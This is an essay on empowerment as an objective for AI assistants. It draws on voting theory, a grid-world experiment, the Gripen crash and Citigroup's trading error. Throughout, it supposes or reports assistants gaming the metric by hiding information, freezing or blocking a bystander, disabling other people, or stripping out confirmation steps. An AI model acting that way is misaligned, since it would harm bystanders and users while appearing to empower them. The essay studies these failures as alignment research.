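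"Chaotic Hurricanes" is harder. Whatever the system does, some hurricanes will form in new places and others won't form, while the total stays roughly the same. The system could cool the data centre normally, and the hurricanes would hit uninhabited land of little economic value. Or it could direct them at industrial countries to destroy their ability to emit greenhouse gases. Neither a hurricane count nor a global average would distinguish the two plans. A record of where each hurricane lands would, but even harmless cooling changes that record a great deal.

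A noise-free measure of empowerment that records where hurricanes land would credit anyone who sneezed with deciding which city the next one hits. The system in Filan's example can aim a hurricane, but the person who sneezes can't. This difference depends on what each of them knows, so no choice of what to record about the weather captures it.

### Whose knowledge should count

Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, has argued that an AI should calculate people's empowerment with its own model of the world. In an online discussion, a critic had pointed out that people often give up options for safety, for example by putting a fence at the top of the stairs, and thought an AI would have to understand human irrationality to see why. Cannell replied that fences can increase empowerment, because death and disability reduce it so much. A small child doesn't understand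 what the fence is for. If the AI relied on the child's model of the world, it might leave the stairs open, but with its own better model it would put the fence up.

Cannell is right that the AI should use its own knowledge to predict what happens to somebody who falls downstairs. But channel capacity is calculated as if the child had the same knowledge, as it was for the person in the corridor. A child who knew everything the AI knows about stairs wouldn't fall down them by mistake, and for that child the open staircase would be one more option. The AI has a reason to put up the fence only if it predicts that the real child might fall. To predict that, it needs a model of the child's mistakes, though it may not need a theory of irrationality.

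Suppose that the child has 5.1 bits of empowerment per step with the stairs open and 5.0 with the fence. An assistant with the discount factor of 0.99 used for the button panels would put up the fence if the risk of a fatal fall were above about 0.02 per cent per step. If it assumed that the child had the assistant's knowledge when choosing actions, it would estimate the risk as zero and take the fence down.

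The same assumption credits people with control over chaotic systems that only the AI could steer. Much of the noise in a model reflects what the AI doesn't know. Air movements it hasn't measured count as noise, but once it measures them they become part of the known starting state. Suppose better instruments reduced the variance of the unexplained movements in the weather example from a million times that of the gesture's effect to an equal amount. The person's measured empowerment would rise from almost nothing to half a bit, although the person had learned nothing. An assistant could therefore raise its user's score by launching weather satellites without sharing the forecasts.

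Chaos limits how far this could go for the weather. To trace the effect of a gesture, the AI would have to know the surrounding air more precisely than the gesture disturbs it, and account for every other disturbance until the end of the horizon. If Heninger and Johnson are right, no AI will manage that over a month. In the discussion below their post, one commenter calls chaotic systems "steerable" because an arbitrarily weak influence is enough for somebody who knows the dynamics and the current state. Another replies that this works only with continued intervention. Under Cannell's choice, waving today therefore probably doesn't count as steering next month's weather.

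Empowerment calculated with the AI's model credits people with steering anything that the AI can predict and they can't, and an AI can often predict its own behaviour. Suppose an assistant gives each of 1,024 gestures a different drastic response, such as cancelling a particular contract or flooding a particular field, and keeps the list secret. The responses look random to the person, but they are perfectly reproducible in the AI's model, so the person has 10 bits of empowerment. This is the most practical way to make the world hypersensitive, since it needs neither chaos nor a long horizon. It also avoids the noise in the air, because a camera can pick up the gesture before the noise blurs its effects.

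A better rule would use the AI's knowledge to predict what each action leads to, and the person's knowledge to predict which action they would choose. The secret list would then add nothing to the score of a person who had never seen it, and the assistant could raise the score by publishing the list. A drawback is that options the person doesn't know about count for little. Someone who has just moved to a city knows few of its streets, so an assistant that didn't look ahead might not object to closing the others. If it did look ahead, it would expect the newcomer to learn the streets and would have a reason to give them a map.

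People who can't predict a system often try to make it less sensitive. AI Impacts gives the example of pinball, in which even an ideal player can't plan more than a few bounces ahead. A machine could beat a human player by reacting faster, or by hitting the ball so that it avoids the most chaotic parts of the table. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post says that expert human players already avoid those parts. Players who maximized their empowerment over where the ball ends up, calculated without noise, would instead aim for the bumpers.

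## A vote in which everyone is decisive: hypersensitivity shared by many people

Much of what a person can't predict about the world is what other people will do. If many people share a hypersensitive world, each can change the outcome with a small action, but so can everyone else.

A vote is the simplest example of the problem. Suppose 101 people vote yes or no on a proposal. It passes under majority rule if at least 51 vote yes, and under parity if the number of yes votes is odd. Parity is the most sensitive rule possible because changing any single vote always changes the result, but no sensible committee would use it.

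### Influence without control

A voter's influence is the probability that changing their vote would change the result if everyone else votes yes or no at random. O'Donnell (2014), in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, credits the idea to the geneticist Lionel Penrose and says that the lawyer John Banzhaf independently popularised it. With 101 voters under majority rule, a vote is decisive only if the other 100 split evenly, which has a probability of about 0.08 (the number of ways to choose 50 voters out of 100, divided by 2¹⁰⁰). Under parity, every voter's influence is exactly 1 because changing any one vote always changes the result.

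But a voter under parity who can't see the other votes has no control over the result. If the other 100 people vote at random, the number of yes votes among them is equally likely to be odd or even. The proposal then passes half the time whichever way the last person votes, so that vote carries 0 bits of information about the result. Under majority rule, the last vote raises the chance that the voter's side wins from 50 to 54 per cent, so it carries about 0.005 bits.

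Suppose the voter knows how everyone else has voted and those votes are final. Parity gives this voter 1 bit, because their vote decides whether the measure passes. Majority rule gives 1 bit when the others are tied and 0 bits otherwise, for an average of 0.08 bits.

Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, makes the same distinction. A voter with high influence can noticeably affect the result if they can see all the other votes. Mossel uses resilience to describe power without that access. A rule is resilient if fixing the votes of any small group barely changes the odds. Parity is perfectly resilient. Even if 100 of the 101 voters agreed on how to vote, the odds would stay at 50–50 as long as the last one tossed a coin. Under majority rule, ten people who agreed to vote yes would raise the proposal's chance from 50 to about 85 per cent.

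In one of Mossel's examples, a single voter can reverse the other voters' majority decision. This voter can choose the result only if they know which side is ahead.

The table also includes dictatorship, in which one person's vote decides. The last column gives the chance that the result changes if each voter has a 1 per cent chance of accidentally casting the wrong vote.

| Rule | Influence of each voter | Bits per voter, other votes random and unseen | Bits per voter, other votes known (average) | Chance that slips change the result |
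|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 43.5% |
| Majority | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 5.4% |
| Dictatorship | 1 for the dictator, 0 for the rest | 1 for the dictator, 0 for the rest | 1 for the dictator, 0 for the rest | 1% |

### Other people as noise or as context

Suppose an assistant chooses the voting rule that maximizes the total empowerment of all 101 voters. (How to weigh one person's power against another's is a separate problem.) If it treats other people's votes as known context, parity scores 101 bits, majority rule 8 and dictatorship 1. If it treats them as noise, the order reverses, with dictatorship still scoring 1 bit, majority rule 0.46 and parity 0.

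The total of 101 bits overstates the voters' combined influence, because the result is a single yes or no, which contains only 1 bit. Each voter's share assumes that the other 100 have finished voting. If two people who wanted opposite results could both see the votes and revise their own, they would keep changing them forever. If only one person could see the votes and went last, that person would decide every result. An assistant could therefore make its user a dictator by telling them how everybody else had voted, even though the rule treats all voters alike. If the calculation instead treats other people as noise, and people act independently, the total can't exceed the information in the result.

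There are also good reasons for including context. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* distinguishes an agent's general ability to affect its future sensor readings from its empowerment in a particular state of the environment. An agent needs the state-specific measure to choose between states. The current state includes votes that people have already cast and displayed, but not votes they are casting at the same moment. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv found that the empowerment of two agents in a grid world depended on how much they interacted and how much information they shared.

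A staircase light with a switch on every landing works by parity, and people like it. Flipping any switch turns the light on if it is off and off if it is on. People usually use the switches one at a time, and they can undo a mistake with another flip. They can also see whether the light is on, so they don't need to know how the other switches were used. But if 101 people had to set their switches simultaneously and couldn't change them afterwards, none of them would have any control over the light.

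*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats each agent's own actions as its signal and other agents' actions as noise that reaches it through their shared dynamics. The program runs the water-filling calculation for each agent in turn and repeats this until no agent can gain by spreading its actions differently.

The lever that moves a heavy load shows what this does to hypersensitivity. Suppose n people push levers connected to the same load, with perfectly steady hands. Each person's pushes have variance P, the gain is g, and the observation noise has variance N. Each person's empowerment is then

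C = ½ log₂(1 + g²P / (g²(n − 1)P + N))

The other people's pushes pass through the amplifier and grow with the gain, just as tremor did. Each person's empowerment can't exceed ½ log₂(1 + 1/(n − 1)), however high the gain. This limit is half a bit for two people and 0.007 bits for 101. An assistant that used this formula would soon stop benefiting from making shared things more sensitive. It could do much better by giving each person a separate load.

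In one of the paper's simulations, two agents interfered with each other because an elastic tendon joined the tips of their pendulums. Each agent had its own motor and tried to maximise its influence over its own pendulum's angle. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to reach the upright position and hold the weaker one back. Agents with similarly strong motors could both get their pendulums upright, but each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. If the stronger agent instead tried to raise its partner's empowerment, the partner could get its pendulum upright with a motor too weak to do it alone.

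The other simulation was a flock of 125 agents that normally turned towards the average direction of their neighbours. With this rule alone, they all came to face the same way and lost individual control over their headings. When each agent also maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In a flock of 100 where every agent worked to empower a single leader, the leader moved against the rest, who lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction.

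The researchers suggest that maximising empowerment may also make a group easier to steer with small signals. They compare this with ants carrying a load together, where one briefly informed ant can redirect the group through a maze that no ant could solve alone. They have not yet tested the idea by steering a group towards a goal. If they are right, it would be important to know whether a member that did not know the way could redirect the group just as easily.

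Treating other people as noise removes the incentive to create a parity vote, but it gives an assistant that serves one person a reason to stop everyone else from acting. If two people with the unsteady hands of the original example share a very sensitive load, each has about half a bit of empowerment. Locking one person's lever raises the other's empowerment to 3.33 bits. Likewise, stopping 100 people from voting under parity raises the remaining voter's empowerment from zero to 1 bit.

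Requiring a voting rule to be monotone also rules out parity, without treating people as noise. A rule is monotone if changing a vote from no to yes can never turn a pass into a failure. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) prove that no monotone rule has a higher total influence than majority rule, whose total influence is about 8 for 101 voters. Parity reaches 101 because a yes vote helps the proposal half the time and defeats it the other half. An assistant restricted to monotone rules could still make people more influential, but only in the direction they had chosen. The restriction is hard to apply when outcomes have no natural order, as with a secret list of drastic responses to 1,024 gestures.

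### One slip in a hundred

The slip rates in the table come from a standard problem in the mathematics of voting. O'Donnell imagines that faulty machines misrecord each vote independently, with some small probability. A rule's noise stability measures how well its result survives these errors. Here people make the errors instead of machines, but the calculation is the same.

Under parity, an even number of slips cancels out and an odd number changes the result. With 101 voters and a slip rate of 1 per cent, the chance of an odd number is

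(1 − 0.98¹⁰¹) / 2 = 43.5%

The 101 voters make about one slip between them on average, so the result matches what they meant only slightly more often than a coin toss would. With 1,001 voters, it is practically a coin toss. A person alone with a sensitive lever can protect themselves by being careful, but this hardly helps a voter, because the other 100 people's slips still change the result 43.4 per cent of the time.

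Majority rule is much less sensitive to slips, since a slip matters only in a close vote. Slips change the result in 5.4 per cent of votes among 101 people, and the figure approaches 6.4 per cent as the number of voters grows. Two-level majorities, like an electoral college, are less stable. Mossel's formula gives about 16 per cent for an election with many equal states and many voters in each.

Mossel also states that parity has the lowest noise stability of any yes-or-no rule. Among rules that make both results equally likely, dictatorship is the most stable, which O'Donnell calls "somewhat disappointing" for anyone who cares about fair elections. But if each voter can have only a tiny influence, no such rule is appreciably more stable than majority rule in a large election. *Noise stability of functions with low influences* contains the original proof of this result, the Majority Is Stablest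 theorem.

Slips also remove the advantage that parity had when people knew one another's votes. Suppose each voter knows how everybody else intends to vote but not who will slip. With a slip rate of 1 per cent, the information that a voter's intention carries about the result falls from 1 bit to 0.012 under parity, and from 0.08 bits to about 0.024 under majority rule. Majority rule then gives each voter about twice as much control as parity. An assistant that measured empowerment from the recorded votes, which already include any slips, would still score parity at 1 bit per person.

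All these figures assume that people vote independently and are equally likely to choose yes or no. If 60 of the 101 intend to vote yes, slips at this rate will almost never overturn the majority, but parity will still give the wrong result 43.5 per cent of the time. When voters influence one another or respond to the same information, the stage at which errors occur also matters. *Thoughts on Noise and Quantum Computation* describes an election that is sensitive to small errors in the signals people base their votes on, but extremely stable against errors in counting the votes.

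### An assistant for one person in a shared room

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, the main experiment on assistance in a world with several people, found a different kind of harm. A simulated user and a bystander move around a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes, each trying to reach a goal. When either reaches their goal, it moves to another open cell. An assistant learns by trial and error to help the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment or by inferring and supporting the user's goal. It gets no reward for helping the bystander.

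The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
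| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

More powerful assistants did not always do more harm. The researchers suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. The two objectives differed significantly only for these assistants, which had the most freedom to choose how to help.

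The researchers also watched the assistants in some of the worst layouts. One assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. An assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow passage and stood in it. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there. An assistant that could freeze people did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user.

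The percentages are probably not good estimates of how often this would happen in an ordinary shared space. The layout generator was designed to put boxes beside the user at the start, and the definition counts any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small. Leaving the bystander in the corner also counts as harm, partly because the comparison is with an assistant that moves boxes at random and would sometimes have let them out.

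The study treats other people as noise when it calculates empowerment. To score a person's position, the program simulates each of their possible first actions many times while everyone else acts at random. Everyone then moves at random for two more steps, and the program records where the person ends up. The researchers think this explains why the empowerment-maximising assistant froze the bystander less, since its calculation already assumed random movement and gave it no reason to suppress that movement. They suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and removed them.

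This explanation may depend on how the program handles freezing. A bystander who moves at random can still block the user and make the results of the user's actions less predictable. If the calculation accounted for a frozen bystander staying still, freezing could raise the user's empowerment, just as locking the second lever did. So the 27 per cent figure is not evidence that an assistant of this kind would generally leave other people alone.

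Bystanders in the grid and voters under parity lose control for different reasons. A bystander who is frozen or shut in a corner has little influence, because several actions lead to the same place. A voter under parity has the greatest possible influence, because every change of vote changes the result, but can't use it without knowing the other votes. In both cases the person's action can carry zero information about the outcome, so a designer who measured only information couldn't tell them apart. Measuring influence as well would distinguish them, which matters because the bystander needs somebody to move a box, while the voter needs a less sensitive rule.

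The researchers tried a remedy in which the assistant maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 layouts they tested. In 52 per cent of those 106, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. Across the 106 layouts, the bystander reached more goals and the user reached fewer. The remedy also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which becomes less realistic as the number of people grows.

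This remedy would protect people from a parity vote only if the assistant kept treating each person's vote as noise to the others. With two voters, parity would then score 0 bits for each, and the assistant would have no reason to choose it. If the assistant instead assumed that each voter knew the other's vote, parity would score 1 bit for each, higher than any rule that sometimes left one of them without a decisive vote.

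## A fighter aircraft and a trading desk: small human errors in highly responsive systems

People already operate machines that turn small movements into large effects, and investigators have reconstructed some of their failures second by second. Two examples are Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen fighter and a share-trading system at Citigroup in London. The Gripen's designers wanted an agile aircraft, and the bank wanted to trade hundreds of shares with one instruction. Neither was trying to maximise empowerment, but both systems had high gain and a skilled operator, and in both an ordinary human error had a very large result.

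### An unstable aircraft

The Gripen is unstable below the speed of sound. Its lift acts slightly ahead of its centre of gravity, so if a gust raises the nose, it tends to keep rising, like the upright pendulum once it starts to tip. In a stable aircraft, the airflow would push the nose back down. According to FV-Nytt's *JAS-kommissionens rapport om Gripen-projektet* (1994), a Swedish air force magazine's account of a parliamentary inquiry, the Gripen can become uncontrollable within about a second if nothing corrects this. The designers accepted the instability for better performance.

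No pilot reacts fast enough to balance such an aircraft, so a computer constantly adjusts the control surfaces (the movable parts of the wings and the small foreplanes near the nose). The pilot's stick sends signals to this computer. Its forward or backward angle sets a target load in g, and its sideways angle sets a target rate of roll. As in the pendulum with a dial, the person chooses a result and the machine handles the instability. But the Gripen's computer uses the same surfaces to steer the aircraft and to keep it stable, and their turning speed is limited.

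Aeroseum's *The Gripen* recounts that on 2 February 1989 the first Gripen prototype began to swing violently from side to side as it came in to land from its sixth flight. It skidded off the runway and somersaulted. The pilot survived, and on 8 August 1993 he flew the first production Gripen in a display over central Stockholm. By then he had 4,364 hours of military flying experience and had given about 50 displays in the Gripen.

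Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993) describes the second crash. The pilot finished a slow left turn at about 300 km/h, 270 metres up, and moved the stick to the right to level the wings. The movement was about as large as in rehearsal, but he had already been holding the stick 2 degrees to the right to keep the turn steady. The stick therefore briefly reached its limit, and the roll accelerated about 25 per cent faster than in rehearsal. Although he reversed the stick early, the aircraft rolled about 20 degrees past level.

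His correction drove the control surfaces at their top speed, and the aircraft began to respond later and later to the stick. It rolled past level again and ended up banked 35 degrees to the right with its nose down. He pulled the stick back hard. Because of the delay, the computer was raising the nose at the same moment, and the two commands added up. The nose rose faster than the surfaces could move to stop it, even with the stick fully forward. The pilot lost control about 2.5 seconds after the end of the turn. He ejected unhurt. About fifteen people on the ground reported injuries, most of them minor, though one woman spent about three weeks in hospital with burns.

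### How corrections can make an error grow

Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation. Statens haverikommission lists high sensitivity to the stick as one of the conditions for it, along with a demanding task and, usually, something that surprises the pilot. The other condition is a mismatch between what the pilot expects and what the aircraft does, which a delay alone can cause.

The aircraft's control surfaces can only turn so fast, so larger corrections take longer. If a surface can turn 50 degrees a second (an invented figure), it needs 0.08 seconds to move 4 degrees, but 0.8 seconds to swing 40 degrees from one side to the other.

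A simplified example shows what lateness does. Let x be the number of degrees by which the wings are off level, and suppose that at every step the pilot makes a correction of 1.5 times the error. If corrections take effect at once, then

next x = x − 1.5 × x

and an error of 4 degrees becomes −2, then 1, then −0.5, and dies away. If each correction arrives one step late, then

next x = x − 1.5 × (previous x)

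and the error runs 4, 4, −2, −8, −5, 7, 14.5 and keeps growing. The pilot follows the same rule in both cases. If the aircraft responded only a third as strongly, so that each correction was half the error, the late corrections would give 4, 4, 2, 0, −1, −1, −0.5, and the wings would settle. A sensitive system therefore tolerates less delay than a sluggish one. A real pilot who sees the error growing also makes larger corrections, which keeps the surfaces at top speed for longer and increases the delay.

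Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), engineers at Saab, which built the Gripen, put the usual safety margin of such a control system at 45 degrees of phase, or an eighth of a cycle. If the aircraft were rocking once a second, an extra delay of an eighth of a second would use up that margin. Pilots can't stop the oscillation by trying harder, because their reactions are part of it, so Statens haverikommission's remedy is to let go of the stick.

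The usual empowerment score wouldn't reflect this kind of failure, because it is calculated from fixed action sequences, which don't include a pilot's late reactions to the aircraft. The score might fall a little because control surfaces moving at top speed can't follow every movement of the stick, but a predictable delay doesn't lower it if the horizon is long enough.

### Warnings that came too late

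The Gripen gave its pilot little warning of trouble. Its small stick had a plain spring and felt the same whether or not the control surfaces were keeping up with the pilot's commands. Statens haverikommission describes the aircraft's behaviour as practically binary, normal until it suddenly became uncontrollable. A National Academies Press volume likewise calls the onset of such oscillations "cliff-like" when limits on the control surfaces cause them.

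The aircraft had a warning light for control surfaces moving at top speed. But engineers had delayed all the aircraft's warnings by about a second to prevent false alarms, without analysing how the delay would affect each one. The light came on at about the time the pilot pushed the stick fully forward, and by then he had no control left. An evaluation earlier that year had found the warning a nuisance during hard manoeuvres and recommended making it less sensitive or removing it.

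Simulator tests had given a better warning. A test engineer had made the simulated aircraft stall with a few full movements of the stick. A test pilot reproduced the result with more difficulty and judged the margins sufficient, and the report was marked "No action". The simulator may have made people too calm. In landing tests, all three pilots for whom Statens haverikommission gives figures moved the stick less in the simulator than in the air, two of them by more than two-thirds. An assistant that learned how steady its user was from calm practice sessions would likewise overestimate that steadiness.

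After the crash, the manufacturer and the defence procurement agency proposed removing the delay from the warning, softening the aircraft's response and tightening the tests. Their joint group thought the basic problem was that the pilot had been free to give larger and faster commands than he needed or the system could handle. FlightGlobal later reported trials of software with 11 filters that limited stick commands when the control surfaces neared their top speed and removed the delay when the pilot quickly changed direction.

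French officials told the Swedish investigators that their own unstable fighter, the Rafale, had no such oscillations. Their rule was to always put stabilisation first, so the computer sometimes ignored the pilot's commands, and they accepted the loss of peak performance.

### Fifty-eight million of the wrong thing

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a client's trade. The order screen had one box for the value of the sale and another for the quantity, in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity box. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

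Two British regulators investigated. Their findings are in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), and the two agree on the main figures. (Multiplying the units by the price gives about $446 billion, slightly more than either notice states.)

The trader did check the order. One field normally showed the order's total value, but the price feed behind it was down and the system substituted a price of −1. The field read −58,000,000, which looked like the right number for a sale. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader didn't look at them.

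A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible. The full list was 40 screens long. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom, and because of the missing price it showed only that the system could not find the total. Sixty-five of the warnings were for hard blocks, which traders can't override. The rest were soft, and the trader overrode them all with a single button. A last window showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

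| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks on individual orders | 58 | $248bn |
| Sent on after the trader's confirmation | 291 | $196bn |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Released for gradual sale over the day | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended by automatic controls during the sale | 242 | $163bn |
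| Still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The trading program divided each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. Even so, it sold an average of about $100 million a minute, and at that rate would have passed the intended $58 million in about 35 seconds. Within five minutes, an index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent from its previous close. The bank lost $48 million, and regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million.

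The team that monitored such trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it failed to pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As the market fell, staff on that desk phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why. A second monitoring team's software had filtered out most of the alerts, and the team's email arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The most important missing safeguard was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by the time of the accident. London added the same limit eleven days after the accident. The bank also lowered the limit for a single share order from $2 billion to $250 million. Another control suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5 to 15 per cent during the turbulence of March 2020 and never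 reviewed it. After the accident, the bank returned it to 5 per cent.

### Slips and mistakes

The psychologist Donald Norman distinguishes slips from mistakes. A slip is an action that differs from what the person intended. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the intention is wrong, often because they misunderstood the situation.

Typing the number into the wrong box was almost certainly a slip. The Prudential Regulation Authority called the person an "experienced trader", according to Daily Sabah's *UK regulators slap Citi with $79M fine over trading, control failures* (2024), and such a person would have known what the boxes were for. Clicking through the warnings looks more like a mistake, because the trader meant to send the basket but believed, after seeing the false reading, that it was worth $58 million.

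The Gripen is harder to classify. The first stick movement was close to a slip, since the pilot wanted a normal roll but got a full-strength one by starting the movement from a different position. The pilot also flew the turn more steeply and lower than the display plan allowed, which was not a slip and not clearly a mistake. Statens haverikommission attributes this partly to ambition and partly to poor instruments. The movements during the oscillation were reflexes, so it is doubtful that the pilot formed an intention for each one.

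The distinction between slips and mistakes matters for the proposal to measure empowerment from a person's intentions instead of their actions. A slip weakens the link between intention and action, so this measure can detect it, but a mistake leaves the link intact. The trader who clicked "OK" intended to send the basket and did send it, so the click would be scored as a success. To detect the mistake, the measure would have to start from what the trader wanted the sale to achieve.

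### What safeguards cost in bits

A confirmation step makes a person express the same intention twice. If slips are independent and happen once in a hundred actions, an unintended order gets through only when the person slips twice in a row, about once in 10,000 orders. Confirmation works much less well for mistakes, because someone who has misread the situation will usually confirm the wrong order. Citigroup's last window showed the true figure, but the trader believed they had already checked it.

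A confirmation step can lower an empowerment score because it takes time. Suppose the horizon is ten turns and every press on the panel of 1,024 buttons leaves its own trace. Ten presses carry 100 bits if the person never slips, and 85 bits at a slip rate of 10 per cent. If every press needs a confirmation, there is time for only five presses, which carry at most 50 bits. An assistant that maximises the score would remove the confirmation step, even if its calculation included the slips.

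Hard limits work against both slips and mistakes, since nobody has to notice the error. They stop people from carrying out their intentions only when the action is extreme. If a trader repeated the London slip at that day's index value, a $4 billion block would stop any order intended to be worth more than about $520,000. It would not stop a trader who added a zero to $58 million. However, the block would only lower an unmodified empowerment score. If the trader could sell any amount up to $444 billion in steps of $1 million, there would be 444,000 distinguishable outcomes, or 18.8 bits. Capping sales at $4 billion leaves 4,000 outcomes, or 12 bits. The FCA regards such a block as the primary protection against this error, but it would lower the trader's score by 6.8 bits by removing options that no trader at that desk is likely to want.

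The Gripen's filters also mean that a hard push on the stick and a very hard one can now have the same effect. An assistant that looked further ahead might still value the filters, because a pilot in an intact aircraft has more options than one who has ejected. But it would value them only if its model of the pilot included reflexes and slips.

Delay can help or harm, depending on where it occurs. Spreading the sale over the day gave the trader time to stop most of it. In the Gripen, delay caused the crash, because the pilot was steering by the aircraft's response, which was out of date. A pause before an irreversible step is useful if the person can see what is about to happen and cancel it, but a pause in a system that the person is continuously correcting makes the corrections worse. An empowerment score with a one-minute horizon would count the gradual sale as a loss, because the effects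 of large and small orders would not yet have had time to differ much. With a one-day horizon, it would not. At horizons longer than a second or two, the score would barely penalise the Gripen's delay.

Undo lets a person reverse an action without making the action less powerful. It doesn't usually reduce the score, because every outcome is still available to someone who doesn't use it. It adds little to an immediate count of outcomes, since going back leads to a state the person could have had by doing nothing. Undo is worth more to an assistant that looks ahead, if the error would otherwise have closed off later options. Such an assistant therefore has less reason to remove undo than any of the other three safeguards.

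Both accidents show how quickly the chance to undo an error can pass. The Gripen's pilot judged that he was too low to recover from the stall, and a few thousand metres of extra height might have let him. The trader could cancel what remained but not the $1.4 billion already sold, and cancelling took several attempts. Cancelling also depended on noticing the error, which the trader did eleven minutes after the warnings appeared, while checking a junior colleague's entry on another screen.

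## A robot that asks for confirmation: measuring power by the goals people can reach

Confirmation steps, hard limits and warnings exist because people make errors, and an assistant that maximises channel capacity has little reason to provide any of them. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham have proposed a different measure of human power that accounts for human error. They published a first version in July 2025 as *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and revised the theory in 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. No other known proposal for empowering assistants deals with human error so directly. In one of their examples, a robot asks a person to repeat an order because the first one might have been a slip.

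### Counting goals instead of signals

Heitzig and Potham define a goal as anything a person might want to be true of the world, such as the light being on, and represent it as the set of states in which it is true. The robot takes a wide range of possible goals and works out how likely the person would be to reach each one if they wanted it. It doesn't try to find out which goal the person has, because people's goals change and are hard to infer.

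The result is goal-attainment capability, C, the discounted probability that a person, behaving as people do, reaches a given goal. It is 1 once the person has reached the goal and 0 if the world has come to an end without it. In every other state,

C now = γ_h × (expected C one step later)

The discount factor γ_h is slightly less than one and represents the person's patience. The robot predicts what each action leads to using its own knowledge, but predicts which action the person would take using a model of human behaviour. That model can include slips, habits and ignorance.

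A person's individual power, I, combines the capabilities for all the possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

Someone who can reach any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, the same as their empowerment in a deterministic world. The exponent ζ, which must be greater than 1, expresses a preference for reliability. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of possible outcomes. If ζ were 1, both would have 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the first person still has 1 bit, but the second has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

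Power can also be negative. If only the four rooms count as goals, a person in the corridor with four doors who knows where they lead has 2 bits. A person who can reach only one room has 0 bits. A person in the faulty lift reaches each room with a probability of one quarter, so the sum is 4 × 1/16 and power is −2 bits. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2 partly because complete control then scores as far above zero as pure chance scores below it.

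A person who has to guess which door leads where also has −2 bits of power, although their empowerment is 2 bits. In the hypersensitive world, the secret list of 1,024 drastic responses gives a person 10 bits of empowerment but −10 bits of power. Publishing the list would raise their power to 10 bits if they never made a slip.

The 2025 paper *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* gives a small example. A robot can do task A or task B, and a person wants one of them. If the robot just does A, the person has 0 bits of power. If it offers two unlabelled buttons and secretly decides what they do, the person has −1 bit at ζ = 2. If it labels the buttons and commits to honouring the labels, the person's power approaches 1 bit as their choices become more reliable. To give the robot an incentive to make this commitment, Heitzig and Potham have it model the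 person as expecting the worst response it hasn't ruled out. They chose this assumption for its effect on the robot and do not claim that it is realistic.

They also prove a link with channel capacity. For a single choice by a perfectly rational person, with each possible outcome as a goal, individual power is never less than

max over p(a) of [ I(A; S) − (ζ − 1) × H(S | A) ]

At ζ = 1, this expression is ordinary empowerment. At ζ = 2, it subtracts the remaining randomness a second time, which explains the −2 bits in the faulty lift. The inequality can fail if the person makes errors, because errors lower individual power but not the capacity.

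### People, time and chance

Heitzig and Potham then combine the power of everyone affected:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people, and ξ sets how strongly the robot protects those with the least power. The 2025 paper uses ξ = 1. At that value, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one could make up for reducing the other to 0 bits. At ξ = 7, no gains to 127 other people who start with 1 bit each could make up for that loss.

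*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* describes a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the manager's colleagues to organise their own work. An assistant that considered only the manager's power would ignore the colleagues. An assistant using Heitzig and Potham's formula would usually give more weight to a colleague with few options than to a manager with many.

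The formula also gives a sensible answer for the vote among 101 people. Suppose each person might want the proposal to pass or to fail. The robot averages over everyone else's possible goals, so the other votes look random to any one voter. Each person then has −1 bit of power under parity and −0.78 bits under majority rule. Under dictatorship, the dictator has 1 bit and everyone else has −1. At ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the formula ranks majority rule first, which total channel capacity never did. The combined scores are −7.44 for majority rule, −7.65 for dictatorship and −7.66 for parity.

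The last step covers the future:

L = −log₂ of the expected value of (Σ γ_r^t × 2^(−ηP))^ρ

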